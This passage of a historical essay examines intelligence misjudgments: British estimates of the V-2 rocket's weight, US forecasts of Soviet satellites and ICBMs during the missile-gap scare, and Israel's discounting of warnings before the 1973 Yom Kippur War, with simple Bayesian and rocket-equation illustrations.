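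The V-2 burned alcohol with liquid oxygen. It carried them in light tanks and pumped them into a separate combustion chamber, and only that chamber had to withstand the full pressure. On Collier's figures, the rocket weighed nearly 13 tons at launch, and about nine of those were alcohol and oxygen. The standard rocket equation shows how much this mattered:

$$\Delta v = v_e \ln\frac{m_0}{m_1}$$

Here $\Delta v$ is the speed the rocket gains, ignoring gravity and air resistance, $v_e$ is the speed of its exhaust, $m_0$ is its weight at launch and $m_1$ is its weight when the fuel has run out. If half of a cordite rocket is casing, $m_0/m_1$ cannot exceed 2, and the logarithm is at most 0.69. For the V-2, the ratio was about 13 to 4, and the logarithm was 1.18. With the same exhaust speed, the V-2 would therefore reach about 1.7 times the cordite rocket's speed. Range increases roughly with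 the square of speed, so the V-2 would travel nearly three times as far.

The experts had good reason, then, to doubt that a simple cordite rocket could reach London from France. To make the reports fit, they gave it a second stage or a giant mortar to start it on its way. The estimates that reached senior officials and ministers varied as follows:

| Date | Estimate from | Total weight (tons) | Warhead (tons) |
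|---|---|---|---|
| 11 April 1943 | War Office paper | 9.5 | 1.25 |
| 14 May 1943 | Sandys | 70 | up to 10 |
| 26 June 1943 | Jones's section | 40–80 | – |
| 28 June 1943 | Sandys | 60–100 | 2–8 (explosive only) |
| November 1943 | Sir Stafford Cripps, aircraft production minister | 60–70 | 10 |
| 16 July 1944 | Jones | – | 3–7 |
| 10 August 1944 | Jones | about 12 | about 1 |
| *True figures* | | *nearly 13* | *just under 1* |

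The earliest estimate of the weight was more accurate than any made in the next sixteen months, but this was mostly luck. The War Office paper described a thin missile 95 feet long, twice the real length, and its figures also seem to be based on the mistaken assumption that the rocket used solid fuel.

Jones was less consistently right than he later suggested. In 1947 he contrasted his section's estimate of the rocket's weight, 12 tons, with the experts' 80. But the summary of his section's June 1943 report, reproduced in German History in Documents and Images' *Miracle Weapons*, gives 40 to 80 tons. In July 1944 he still thought, from craters in Germany and Poland, that the warhead might weigh several tons. He reached the right answer only about four weeks before the rockets fell.

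Using the inflated figures, the Ministry of Home Security calculated that if one rocket with a ten-ton warhead fell on London every hour for a month, the attacks might in theory kill 108,000 people. By early autumn officials had plans to move 100,000 Londoners to safer areas. The inflated figures also made reports of the rocket harder to believe.

### Cherwell's hoax and the Peenemünde raid

Lord Cherwell, a physicist and Churchill's scientific adviser, told the Defence Committee on 29 June 1943 that he doubted the Germans would spend so much effort on a rocket so unwieldy and so hard to reconcile with what British scientists thought possible. The objects at Peenemünde lay in the open without camouflage, which suggested to him that the Germans wanted the British to see them. He suspected a hoax meant to hide a real weapon, possibly a pilotless aircraft.

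Sandys replied that a successful hoax would lead British bombers to attack one of Germany's most valuable stations. Jones could show that the station was valuable from a German Air Ministry clerk's circular about applying for petrol coupons. The clerk had listed the experimental stations, apparently in order of importance, and had put Peenemünde above others that Jones knew to be important. The clerk could hardly have expected the British to read the circular, so it was very unlikely to be part of a deception. Jones told the committee that the evidence for the rocket was stronger than his evidence for German radio beams had been in 1940, when he had been right.

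Although they disagreed, Cherwell and Sandys both assumed that if the photographs showed a real rocket, it must be enormous. Sandys concluded that Britain faced an enormous rocket, while Cherwell concluded that the object was not a rocket. A light rocket would have answered most of Cherwell's objections, but none of the main estimates before the committee described one. *Rocket man*, an article from the Institution of Mechanical Engineers, credits an engineer named Smith at Fort Halstead with working out a design close to the real one. If that is right, his work had little effect on the figures ministers were using.

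The committee decided to bomb Peenemünde. On the night of 17 August, 597 aircraft attacked the station and 40 did not return. The raid killed about 735 people, most of them foreign forced labourers. Jones claims that it also killed the Germans' chief jet designer and burned the production drawings for the rocket just as they were ready to go to manufacturers. Afterwards the Germans moved final assembly to an underground factory and most test launches to Blizna, in occupied Poland.

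Jones estimated that all this set the Germans back several months, but other problems were also delaying the rocket. By mid-March 1944, crews at Blizna had tried to launch 57 rockets. Only 26 left the ground, most of those broke up in the air, and four reached the target area. The Germans would have had to fix these problems even without the raid on Peenemünde, so nobody can say exactly how much of the delay the raid caused.

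The decision to bomb Peenemünde was sound, although even the lowest rocket weight in Sandys's report, 60 tons, was more than four times the true figure. The committee needed to know only that the Germans were probably developing something dangerous there. Even Cherwell's theory gave some support to an attack, since he thought the rocket was a hoax to hide a real weapon, and the Germans were in fact testing their pilotless aircraft at the same station. This counts against Jones's view that the War Office raised the alarm too early. The alarm led to a useful raid within about four months, when Jones was still as wrong about the weight as everyone else.

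### Two weapons at one station

The pilotless aircraft was the V-1 flying bomb. It belonged to the German air force, while the rocket belonged to the army. It looked like a small fighter, carried a warhead about the same size as the rocket's, and was usually catapulted from a ramp. It was easy to mistake an informant's report of one weapon for a report of the other. One well-placed source, for example, described an "air mine with wings" that had a rocket drive and took off from a catapult.

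These reports were noise in Wohlstetter's sense, largely true but about something else. They especially hampered the search for launching sites. According to Collier, some informants who described launchers for the rocket were probably thinking of other weapons. Their reports fitted the experts' belief that such a heavy missile needed a push to launch, and the British wasted much effort looking for mortars. Nine days after the raid, Sandys still thought the firing sites would most probably have railway lines and turntables (*Extracts from the report by Duncan Sandys on German long-range rocket development*, 1943). In fact, crews could take a V-2 by road to a small concrete platform that was almost invisible from the air.

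At its meeting of 29 June the committee had asked for a separate investigation of jet-propelled aircraft, with Jones closely involved. By the end of August secret sources suggested that there were at least two distinct missiles, and in late September Jones concluded that the German air force was developing a pilotless bomber. Before Christmas he knew its performance in detail. American engineers used this information to design new fuses and gun-aiming equipment, and even with seven or eight months' notice they barely finished in time for the first attacks in June 1944. They would probably have been too late if reports on the pilotless bomber had stayed mixed up with those on the rocket.

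Jones also made a mistake about the flying bomb. Each launching site had a fuel store divided in two by a blast wall. He knew that other German motors used hydrogen peroxide and permanganate together, and that the two had to be stored apart. He then found that men experienced in handling both chemicals had joined the flying bomb regiment, and that the store could hold enough peroxide to send twenty bombs to London. He concluded that the bomb had a peroxide rocket motor. In fact the peroxide drove the catapult, and the bombs arrived already filled with ordinary low-grade fuel. Jones had chosen the simplest explanation of good evidence, and his mistake made no difference to the defences.

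### The rocket that fell in Sweden

The British learned that a large liquid-fuelled rocket was feasible well before they learned what the Germans had built. In late summer 1943 the fuel expert Isaac Lubbock visited the United States and saw American work on liquid fuels, including a pump that fed them into the combustion chamber. British designs had relied on heavy bottles of compressed air for this. Within days of his return he sketched a liquid-fuelled rocket of the size shown in the photographs. Ten of the eleven members of a committee then agreed that such a rocket could carry one to five tons for 200 miles, or up to fifteen tons for 130.

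This should have ended the argument that the rocket was impossible, but it did little to lower the estimates of its weight. The committee had calculated that a rocket of that size could still carry a ten-ton warhead over a shorter range. In October Cherwell still expected that after the war "we should find that the rocket was a mare's nest", an illusory discovery. His objections still assumed a rocket of about sixty tons.

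On 13 June 1944 a test rocket from Peenemünde came down in southern Sweden. British officers who examined the wreckage reported a pump that seemed to be lubricated by the liquid it pumped. Jones's section recognised this design from textbook descriptions of gas liquefaction and inferred that the liquid was oxygen.

This gave Jones a way to sort through his hundreds of reports, many of them bogus. He picked out those that mentioned liquid oxygen, a detail that someone with real access might well know but an inventor of rumours was unlikely to hit on. Only five reports mentioned it, and all five gave strikingly low weights for the rocket and its warhead. They could still have shared one mistaken source, but engineers at Farnborough, who began rebuilding the Swedish rocket on 31 July, soon provided an independent check. Their work confirmed the figures that Jones gave on 10 August, which other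 experts had disputed.

The British remained unsure when the attack would come until it began. *The Long-Range Rocket*, a later chapter of Collier's history, records that in late August the Air Staff expected attacks in the first half of September. Then the Allied armies advanced rapidly through northern France and Belgium, and on 6 September the Vice-Chiefs of Staff decided that London no longer needed to expect rockets. The British knew the V-2's range by then, but the Vice-Chiefs had not used it to work out where the Germans could still launch from. An intelligence officer at the air defence headquarters objected that a V-2 could reach London from the western Netherlands. The first rockets came from The Hague on 8 September.

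### Were the sceptics unreasonable?

Cherwell would have had a strong case if the rocket had weighed 60 tons or more, and part of his case was strong even though it weighed less. Walker notes that even when the British had most of the evidence, they found it hard to believe that Germany would build something so expensive to deliver a ton of explosive inaccurately. This was a fair judgement of the weapon's value, and Walker thinks the V-weapons shortened the war by draining German resources. But Hitler wanted an answer to Allied bombing and did not weigh the costs as Cherwell would have done. Cherwell was also right to take the flying bomb seriously. Walker attributes Cherwell's doubts about the rocket to jealousy of Sandys, but the technical argument is enough to explain them, and Walker's source for the jealousy is David Irving, whom an English court later found to have manipulated historical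 evidence.

Liquid fuel also looks more obvious in hindsight than it was at the time. In January 1932 the German army's head of ballistics reported that black powder was the only practical rocket propellant. The Germans needed another ten years and a large staff to show that liquid fuel was practical.

Still, the sceptics had clues that did not depend on spies. Hermann Oberth had published a treatise on liquid-fuelled rockets in Germany in 1923. The American engineer Robert Goddard had flown one in 1926 and published a paper on them in 1936. One prisoner had told the British that the fuel was alcohol. These clues made a fuel other than cordite a serious possibility, though they did not prove that the Germans had succeeded. Some British experts did allow for an unknown new fuel, but they mostly assumed cordite when calculating the rocket's weight, and the War Office paper did not state the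 assumption. Cherwell was wrong to be so confident in a conclusion that depended on it.

Physics has made great progress by accepting that certain things cannot be done, such as signalling faster than light. Jones called these limits "principles of impotence". He blamed the British disbelief in the V-2 on scientists who had failed at something and were tempted to invent a new principle to excuse the failure. The Germans did the same with radar. Many experts before the war believed that radio valves could not generate centimetre waves. British scientists managed it, and the Germans were astonished to find a centimetric radar in a crashed British aircraft. Jones concluded that the most dangerous case for intelligence is a weapon that the enemy has built and one's own side has failed to build, because one's own experts will then argue against the evidence.

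In *Scientific and Technical Intelligence Analysis*, the CIA analyst Clark found the same pattern in the Cold War. American officials did not take Soviet anti-ship missiles seriously until one sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat in 1967. But Jones and Clark chose memorable cases in which the experts were wrong, and neither counted how often experts had correctly dismissed a rumour. Clark also describes the opposite error. The US Air Force estimated year after year that the Soviet Union was probably developing an advanced radar for its fighters, but about a decade later there was still no sign of it.

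Jones wanted intelligence officers to consult experts, but as one source among several. Experts knew the laws of nature well but knew less about what the enemy was doing. When an expert's opinion conflicted with the other evidence, the officer should re-examine both. In June 1943 that would have meant asking the rocket experts what the object at Peenemünde would weigh if it burned something other than cordite.

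## Sputnik and the missile gap, 1957–1961

After the Second World War the Soviet Union copied the V-2 with the help of German engineers, then built larger rockets of its own. Unlike Cherwell, American analysts did not doubt that such rockets could work. They correctly judged that the Soviet Union could launch a satellite in 1957, but the launch that October still shocked the American public. They then forecast that the Soviet Union would have 140 to 200 intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) ready to fire by mid-1961, but it had only four.

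### What Washington knew about Sputnik

In July 1955 the White House announced that the United States would launch a satellite during the International Geophysical Year, a joint research programme that ran from July 1957 to December 1958. The Soviet Union publicly made the same promise shortly afterwards. *Sputnik and US Intelligence* (Ryan and Keeley, 2017) traces the American intelligence estimates of the Soviet programme. In December 1955 the agencies estimated that the Soviets "could have a relatively uninstrumented vehicle by 1958". A month later the CIA's scientific office thought that an all-out effort might succeed by late 1956 or early 1957. On 12 March 1957, in the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities and Probable Programs in the Guided Missile Field* (1957), the agencies wrote that the Soviet Union would probably make a major effort to be first and that they believed it had "the capability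 of orbiting, in 1957, a satellite vehicle".

The date was harder to predict, because Soviet scientists contradicted one another. In April 1956 the CIA reported that Leonid Sedov, the programme's leading scientist, had said the satellites might not be ready in time. CIA staff could not tell whether he was admitting difficulties or trying to slow the Americans down. By late June 1957 another scientist had told the Soviet press to expect a launch "in the next few months", and a report of 17 July quoted a third as saying September or October. But on 30 September the CIA circulated a remark from a conference in Washington that the satellite was still being tested. Sputnik went up four days later. The US government had strategic warning of the launch but very little tactical warning.

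Ryan and Keeley conclude that there was no intelligence failure. They were writing in the CIA's own journal, but the dated documents largely support them. The weakness in their case is that the CIA had estimated only that the Soviets could launch a satellite. In a 1958 review of its estimates, the agency conceded that "we had not predicted that the Soviets would launch a satellite". The estimate would have been just as correct if the Soviets had waited until 1959. Herbert Scoville, who had worked on the satellite question at the CIA, later described it to trainees as a case in which the agency had guessed right but still not succeeded, because it had too few hard facts to persuade anyone.

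### Why it was still a shock

President Eisenhower had accepted the risk that the Soviet Union would launch a satellite first. CIA officials had warned since 1954 that the first country into orbit would gain great prestige, and the National Security Council agreed in May 1955. Eisenhower nevertheless chose the Navy's Vanguard rocket, parts of which did not yet exist, over an Army proposal that could have been ready a year earlier. Vanguard promised better science and kept the satellite apart from the secret missile programmes. He also hoped that a scientific satellite would establish every country's right to fly over others in space, which would later protect spy satellites. He believed the warnings that a Soviet satellite was coming but discounted those about how people would react to it.

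The public was surprised less by the launch of a satellite than by the Soviet Union doing it first. Many members of Congress were equally unprepared. The CIA had briefed a few senior members, but the records of its committee briefings in 1956 and 1957 cover Soviet missiles and not the satellite estimate. Congressman William Minshall accused the agency of being "asleep at the switch". Ryan and Keeley think nobody had briefed him. Congress controlled the defence budget, so its surprise had consequences even though the president did not share it.

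The government was less prepared for the more serious surprise, which concerned missiles. In March the agencies had no direct evidence that the Soviet Union was developing an ICBM, though they assumed it was and expected one to be ready in 1960 or 1961. On 26 August the Soviet news agency announced a successful test. The CIA's deputy director could tell Congress only that the available intelligence neither confirmed nor contradicted the claim. Sputnik made it much easier to believe, since a rocket that could put a satellite into orbit could also carry a warhead a very long way.

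Eisenhower said on 9 October that Sputnik had not raised his apprehensions by "one iota". He was confident partly because photographs from the U-2, a secret high-altitude spy plane, suggested that the Soviets were not far ahead in missiles. In November Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, advised him to reveal that the United States could photograph Soviet missile sites. Eisenhower refused, so the public had little evidence against which to check Soviet boasts.

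### From one satellite to 500 missiles

Within months, the agencies moved their estimated date for the first Soviet ICBM capability up from 1960–1961 to between mid-1958 and mid-1959, according to the CIA's *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles*. A special estimate that December, the CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957), defined a first capability as ten missiles with trained units at completed launch sites. The agencies thought the Soviet Union could have 100 missiles about a year after the first ten, and 500 after two or at most three years.

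Sputnik was good evidence of the power of Soviet rockets, but not of their accuracy or number. The second satellite, launched in November, weighed 1,120 pounds by the Soviets' account. The analysts calculated that a large two-stage rocket able to lift it could carry a one-ton warhead 5,000 to 6,000 nautical miles. They also noted that a satellite can tolerate guidance errors that would be unacceptable in a missile, since half of all warheads had to land within five nautical miles of their targets. By Bayes' rule, the launches gave almost no indication of how many missiles Soviet factories would build, because they were about as probable whether Soviet leaders wanted ten missiles or 500.

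Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* reprints a chapter in which the journalist Fred Kaplan traces the figure of 500 to an earlier scare about bombers. At a Moscow air display in July 1955, American attachés counted 28 of the new Bison bombers, and Air Force intelligence assumed that about twice as many existed. It estimated future output from the floor space of the Moscow factory, assuming that the workers did two shifts and became faster with practice, and that a second factory would open later. This gave about 500 bombers by the early 1960s. American studies had also found that the Soviets would need about 500 to destroy their presumed targets, so the two calculations seemed to confirm each other.

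CIA economists then examined the tail numbers on photographed Bisons. They found numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but none in between, and concluded that the factory built aircraft in batches of five, not ten as the Air Force had assumed. The bomber forecast was collapsing when Sputnik went up. Kaplan argues that Air Force intelligence then essentially changed "bombers" to "ICBMs" and kept the number. The December estimate is at least consistent with this, because the agencies said they had chosen 500 arbitrarily as the size of a "substantial" force.

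From 1958 the Air Force applied the same method to missile factories, using floor space measured from U-2 photographs. Floor space shows roughly how much a factory could produce at full capacity, but not how much the government has ordered. The analysts knew they had too little evidence about Soviet orders. In the *Post-Mortem on NIE 11-5-57* (1957), a review of the March estimate, they admitted that they could judge Soviet production only by "feasibility and reasonability". In June 1961 the CIA (1961) acknowledged that its missile figures still relied heavily on indirect evidence and ideas about Soviet military thinking.

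The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the error. In February 1959 he announced that his country had organised the mass production of ICBMs, and a CIA paper that June presented this as fact.

### The tests that did not happen

By August 1958 American radar and other sensors had detected only six Soviet ICBM tests. Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, which made America's Atlas ICBM, told Dulles that the CIA must be missing some. In Convair's experience a missile needed at least twenty tests before it was ready for use, so six were too few if the Soviets were about to have 100 ICBMs. The agencies looked for the missing tests and found none. Lanphier had a commercial interest in a large Soviet threat, but he was right that the test count was inconsistent with the forecast. He wrongly concluded that the count was too low, when in fact the forecast was too high.

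A panel of outside experts came to a similar view in August 1959. It had expected 20 to 30 more tests since the previous November, but there had been 15. The panel concluded that the Soviet programme was "deliberate", and the agencies stopped describing it as a possible crash effort, though they lowered their forecasts only gradually. The table uses figures from Bird and Bird's collection to compare two sets of estimates with American analysts' later count of launchers.

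| Date | Agencies' estimate, February 1960 | Air Force estimate, February 1960 | Agencies' estimate, June 1961 | Later count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 35 | 35 | – | 4 |
| Mid-1961 | 140–200 | 185 | 50–100 | 4 |
| Mid-1962 | 250–350 | 385 | 100–200 | 38 |
| Mid-1963 | 350–450 | 640 | 150–300 | 91 |

The agencies disagreed more as time went on. In August 1960 the CIA's preferred forecast for mid-1963 was 400 Soviet missiles, the Air Force's was 700, and the Army and Navy's was 200. The estimate containing these forecasts had 36 dissenting footnotes. By June 1961 the agencies also disagreed about how many ICBMs the Soviets already had. The Army and Navy thought they had "a few", and the Air Force thought they had at least 120.

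The Air Force wanted more bombers and missiles, and a large Soviet force would justify them. The Army and Navy competed with it for money and had an equally obvious motive to estimate low. Their estimates were closest to the truth, but their colleagues dismissed them, partly because of that motive. The head of naval intelligence had also hurt his credibility by refusing for years to believe that the Soviets had an atomic bomb.

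Roland Inlow, a CIA missile analyst, estimated that a force of 500 ICBMs would require numerous factories and up to 500,000 construction workers. Nobody had found signs of such an effort. The Air Force replied that the search had missed them, and intelligence officers at its Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bombers, suggested that the missiles were in barns and monasteries. Howard Stoertz, whose 1968 review appears in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), recalls the general view that failing to find deployed missiles was not evidence that there were none.

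That was too strong. Failing to find something is evidence against it, to a degree that depends on how good the search was. Let $A$ be the claim that a large missile force exists, $N$ the fact that the search found nothing, and $q$ the probability that the search would have found the force if it existed. If the search never mistakes something else for missiles, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(A\mid N)}{P(\text{not }A\mid N)}=(1-q)\,\frac{P(A)}{P(\text{not }A)}$$

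Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a large force exists, and a search finds nothing. If the search had only a 20 per cent chance of finding such a force, the probability falls to about 44 per cent. If it had a 95 per cent chance, the probability falls to about 5 per cent. U-2 flights had covered only part of the Soviet Union, so in 1959 the estimators had some excuse for changing their minds slowly. They had less excuse for responding slowly to the evidence from tests, because they were confident of detecting nearly all the successful ones.

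### The satellites that settled it

Eisenhower approved Corona, the first American spy satellite programme, in February 1958. After more than a dozen attempts it returned usable film in August 1960, and that one mission covered more of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together. By the summer of 1961 Corona had raised $q$ in the formula, because its photographs showed that many suspected launch sites either were not missile sites or were barely under construction.

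Oleg Penkovskiy, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence spying for the West, reported in the spring that the missile gap was a hoax. American sensors had also detected tests of two new kinds of Soviet ICBM, whose development gave the Soviets a reason to build few of the first kind. In September the agencies cut their estimate of current Soviet strength to between 10 and 25 ICBM launchers, which was still too high.

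American analysts had been right that the first Soviet ICBM was a powerful and reliable rocket, and the Soviets went on using it to launch spacecraft. But it was a poor weapon, because it needed enormous launch facilities and its supercooled propellant could not stay in the tanks for long. The analysts later concluded that some time in 1958 the Soviet leaders had decided to deploy only a handful and wait for its successors. No photograph of a factory could have revealed that decision. Still, British analysts with very similar evidence made better estimates of the Soviet ICBM force, so the American error must have come partly from the Americans' assumptions. It is hard to credit the British with a better method, though, because they did poorly on shorter-range missiles.

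Albert Wohlstetter, Roberta's husband and colleague at RAND, objected to the idea of a missile gap during the scare. In notes written in about 1960 on Senator John F. Kennedy's defence speeches, he complained that the phrase referred to the two sides' forces before an attack, when deterrence depends on the forces that would survive it. A country could have more missiles than its enemy and still be unable to retaliate if its missiles were unprotected and close together. He also found the word "gap" "excessively cheery" because it suggested solid ground on the far side, whereas he expected the problem to last.

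His objection to the concept was correct and applied to both parties' arguments. But he also thought American plans were too weak to guarantee retaliation, a judgement that depended on the size of the Soviet force. According to Kaplan, RAND's strategists got their figures only from the Air Force. They tested their conclusions against attacks by 150 or 250 Soviet missiles and thought this cautious, unaware that other agencies expected about 50.

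### Over-correction

The missile gap looks like another case in which a shock lowered the threshold for raising an alarm, and a false alarm followed. But the analysts had not missed Sputnik, so they were not correcting an error of their own. The penalty for missing a threat had grown, now that newspapers and congressmen were accusing them of missing Sputnik.

The speed of the revisions is the best evidence that the threshold moved. In 1957 the agencies took only nine months to make their forecast date for the first Soviet ICBMs about two years earlier. The original date was more accurate. In March they had forecast that a first unit would have prototype missiles in 1960–1961, which was about right, since the Soviets had four launchers in mid-1960. Bringing the estimates back down took until September 1961. It was politically much easier to raise an estimate than to reduce it. When Dulles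 presented lower figures to the Senate in January 1960, Lyndon Johnson, who chaired the hearing, demanded to know why the "yardstick" had changed.

Some of the rise was justified, though. A Soviet rocket had flown, which was good reason to think an early missile force more likely than before. Sputnik also can't explain the bomber scare, which came first and involved the same mistakes. Sputnik probably strengthened an existing habit of mistaking Soviet capacity for Soviet intention.

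Missing evidence also contributed to the false alarm over Iraq, one of McClelland's examples of over-correction. In October 2002 American agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. They tended to read a lack of proof as a sign of concealment. After the 2003 invasion, inspectors found neither stockpiles nor an active nuclear programme.

### Was overestimating the cheaper mistake?

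The estimators' defenders can point to the danger of underestimating the Soviet force. In the State Department's published *National Intelligence Estimate*, analysts calculated that 400 to 500 Soviet ICBMs on launchers in mid-1961 would almost certainly be able to severely damage American bomber bases and unprotected missile sites. If missing such a force might leave the country unable to retaliate, even a small probability that it existed would justify expensive precautions. Some of these, such as dispersing the bombers and putting missiles in submarines, were also useful against a smaller Soviet force. Sherman Kent, who oversaw the national estimates, wrote in February 1961 that he would have preferred to give no figures for deployment, but that the threat was so grave that "we do not have the option whether or not to talk in numbers".

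This is a good reason to take precautions, but not to estimate high. A president can weigh a small chance of disaster only if someone tells him it is small. If analysts have already added a safety margin to their figures, he cannot see it and may add another.

The false alarm cost money and, like any false alarm, made the next warning less credible. It also made Khrushchev's bluff more useful to him during the Berlin crisis. The demand for evidence was part of the reason Francis Gary Powers flew a U-2 over the Soviet Union on 1 May 1960 to photograph suspected missile sites. The Soviets shot him down, which ended the flights over their territory. Albert Wohlstetter, who wanted more protection for the bombers, admitted that keeping them dispersed and on higher alert would somewhat increase the risk of accidental war.

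All this may still have done less harm than losing the power to retaliate. But analysts could have warned of the danger without overestimating it, by reporting their best guess and their worst case separately. The CIA came close to this in May 1961. It estimated current Soviet strength at 50 to 100 missiles, gave 100 to 150 as the most the evidence allowed, and added that a strict reading of the evidence could give fewer than 50.

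## Discounted warnings in the Yom Kippur War of 1973

At about two in the afternoon on 6 October 1973, Egyptian and Syrian forces attacked Israeli positions along the Suez Canal and on the Golan Heights. Israel had captured the Golan and the Sinai peninsula, east of the canal, in the Six-Day War of 1967. The attack came on Yom Kippur, the most solemn day in the Jewish calendar, when most of Israel's reservists were at home or in synagogue. Israeli analysts had seen tanks, guns and missile batteries massing on both fronts but had still rated the risk of war as low, whereas American analysts in 1959 had forecast hundreds of missiles that nobody could find.

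Few countries depended on warning as heavily as Israel, which had a small standing army and needed time to call up its reserves. *Surprise Attack* (Chorev, 1996) describes how the director of military intelligence, Eli Zeira, assured the general staff that he could give them enough notice to do so. They planned on more than 48 hours. The Agranat Commission, which investigated the failure after the war, found no grounds for such an absolute guarantee, which nobody outside Zeira's service had been able to check.

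### The concept

Israelis later called the belief behind this confidence "the concept". According to it, Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft and missiles that could strike deep inside Israel and hold off the Israeli air force, and Syria would not go to war without Egypt. Israeli intelligence did not expect the Arabs to be ready before 1975. On 17 September Zeira told the general staff that Israel's air superiority made an Arab attack impossible for the moment.

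The concept was sound at first. Israeli aircraft had destroyed most of Egypt's air force in a single morning in 1967, and Egyptian leaders did believe that they could not fight again without an answer to Israel's air power. But President Anwar Sadat found a way to fight without a stronger air force. He reduced his aim to crossing the canal and holding a strip of the far bank, which might be enough to restart diplomacy, and he relied on ground-based missiles to keep Israeli aircraft away. *The Yom Kippur War*, a student paper by Segal, Ahn and Jalota (2012), argues that Israeli and American leaders had ruled out a total war and so failed to foresee a limited one.

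Chorev writes that Egypt apparently changed its method shortly before the war, without Israeli intelligence finding out. Although that decision may have been secret, the equipment was not: the CIA's *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (1975) dates the air defences that covered the crossing to early 1971, apart from some newer missiles. Israeli analysts therefore had more than two years to ask what such a dense missile belt might make possible. They made much the same mistake as the British rocket experts of 1943.

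### What the Israelis knew

By the end of 1971 the Israelis knew how the Egyptians intended to cross the Suez Canal and had film of Egyptian troops rehearsing the crossing. Brookings' *Enigma* recounts that on 25 September 1973 King Hussein of Jordan, whose country was formally at war with Israel, flew secretly to a guesthouse near Tel Aviv and told the prime minister, Golda Meir, that the Syrian army was in position to attack. Aerial photographs showed 850 Syrian tanks near the front, up from 250 six months earlier, and 31 anti-aircraft missile batteries, up from two in May.

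Zeira's staff had an explanation for each development. Israeli pilots had shot down a dozen Syrian aircraft on 13 September, so Syria might fear another attack. Egypt had announced an exercise for 1 to 7 October. A few days before the attack, the Egyptians brought heavy bridging equipment up to the canal. The CIA's analysts think this and a large increase in artillery probably led the Israeli general Ariel Sharon to conclude that war would begin within 48 hours. Soviet advisers' families began to leave Egypt and Syria.

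On 5 October the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, approved the highest alert for the regular forces but did not call up the reserves. During the night a trusted agent reported that the war would start the next day. In the morning Meir approved a large mobilisation, but she refused to strike first because she feared losing American support.

Brookings' *The fog of certainty* concludes that the Israelis had enough indicators to avoid surprise and blames their reliance on preconceptions. Avi Shlaim is more careful in *Failures in National Intelligence Estimates* (1976). He thinks the Agranat Commission separated signals from noise more cleanly than anyone could have at the time. Egyptian secrecy was good, and until the last night the Israelis had little reliable evidence of what Sadat had decided. Even so, they had much stronger evidence than the Americans had in 1941. They knew the place and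 method of a possible attack and were unsure only of the intention and the date. An exercise could explain the Egyptian preparations and fear could explain the Syrian ones, but it would have been quite a coincidence for both to peak in the same week.

### The alert of spring 1973

Egypt and Syria had also seemed about to attack in April and May. Zeira thought war unlikely, but the chief of staff, David Elazar, wanted precautions. The army kept a higher level of readiness until August, but no attack came. Most accounts put the cost at $10 million or more.

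The false alarm in May made the October warnings easier to discount. Ephraim Kam, a former analyst at Israel's defence ministry, described a "cry-wolf syndrome", in which repeated false warnings make people less responsive to the next one. The false alarm also made the sceptics more credible. On 3 October Zeira's head of research briefed Meir and reminded her that military intelligence had been right in May.

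Michael Handel, a scholar of strategy who later taught at the US Naval War College, thought that an alert of this kind is very hard to judge even afterwards. An enemy who sees the defender mobilise may cancel or postpone his attack, and then a correct warning looks like a false alarm. Let $p$ be the probability, before the alert, that the enemy planned to attack, and $d$ the probability that he would call a planned attack off. If no attack comes, Bayes' rule gives

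$$P(\text{planned}\mid\text{no attack})=\frac{pd}{pd+(1-p)}$$

If $p$ and $d$ are both 50 per cent, the result is one third. Someone who treats the quiet as proof that the enemy never planned an attack assumes that $d$ is zero.

Egypt may have held back in May 1973 for diplomatic reasons rather than because of the alert. The CIA's analysts thought it still hoped to gain something from a debate in the UN Security Council and from the American–Soviet summit in June. If they were right, Egypt had only postponed the war, and Zeira's success in May was no reason to trust his estimate in October.

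Egypt's rehearsals also made troops at the canal weaker evidence of war. Egyptian soldiers practised the crossing many times in full view of the Israeli positions, and each harmless rehearsal gave the Israelis more reason to expect troops there in peacetime.

### Handel's paradoxes

Handel (1977) concluded in *The Yom Kippur War and the Inevitability of Surprise* that a country's ability to prevent surprise need not be directly related to how much information it has. More reports of troop movements did not help analysts who believed the concept, because they took the reports as further evidence of an exercise. Handel also described several sources of noise, including the enemy, the international scene and the victim's own affairs, and all of these were present in September 1973. Egypt had its exercise, Palestinian gunmen took Jewish emigrants hostage on a train in Austria, and Israel was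 weeks away from an election.

The kind of information still mattered a great deal. The agent's message on the last night persuaded Israel's leaders within hours that war was coming, because it was hard to explain any other way.

Handel's best-known argument is that "the greater the risk, the less likely it seems", and the less risky it therefore becomes. The political scientist James Wirtz explains the steps in a lecture, *Theory of Surprise*. A weak country cannot win an open fight, so it is drawn to plans that will work only if the enemy fails to resist. The stronger country compares the two armies, finds such a plan absurd and dismisses reports of it. This leaves the stronger country unprepared, so the plan can work. In 1984 Handel wrote that surprise gives the attacker the chance to concentrate superior forces at a time and place of its own choosing.

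Egypt fits this description well. The Israelis were right that they would win a long fight, and by 24 October they had crossed the canal themselves and surrounded an Egyptian army. But Sadat could gain politically from a campaign he lost, and he did.

The paradox cannot be true without limit, or the most suicidal plan would be the safest. The chance of success is

$$P(\text{success})=s\,w+(1-s)\,v$$

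where $s$ is the probability of achieving surprise, $w$ the probability of success with surprise and $v$ the probability of success without it. A more daring plan raises $s$ but lowers $w$ and $v$. Suppose a cautious plan has values of 0.3, 0.8 and 0.2, which give a 38 per cent chance of success. A bold one with 0.8, 0.6 and 0.05 does better, at 49 per cent. A reckless one with 0.95, 0.1 and 0 falls to about 10 per cent. Wirtz adds that Handel never fully worked out the causes behind his paradox, and that strong countries seek surprise too. The United States hoped that the atomic bombs would shock Japan into surrender, but it went on preparing to invade.

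Handel advised planning for an attack that comes without warning, and mobilising when in doubt even at very high cost. He wanted several agencies to compete in interpreting the enemy's intentions, with devil's advocates inside each one. Because frequent mobilisation could dull attention, he also asked for detailed criteria for telling real alarms from false ones, such as whether two enemies were mobilising at once. That test would have worked in October 1973. It is less clear how often a country of three million people could have afforded to send its workers to the front on an uncertain warning.

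### How beliefs survive the evidence

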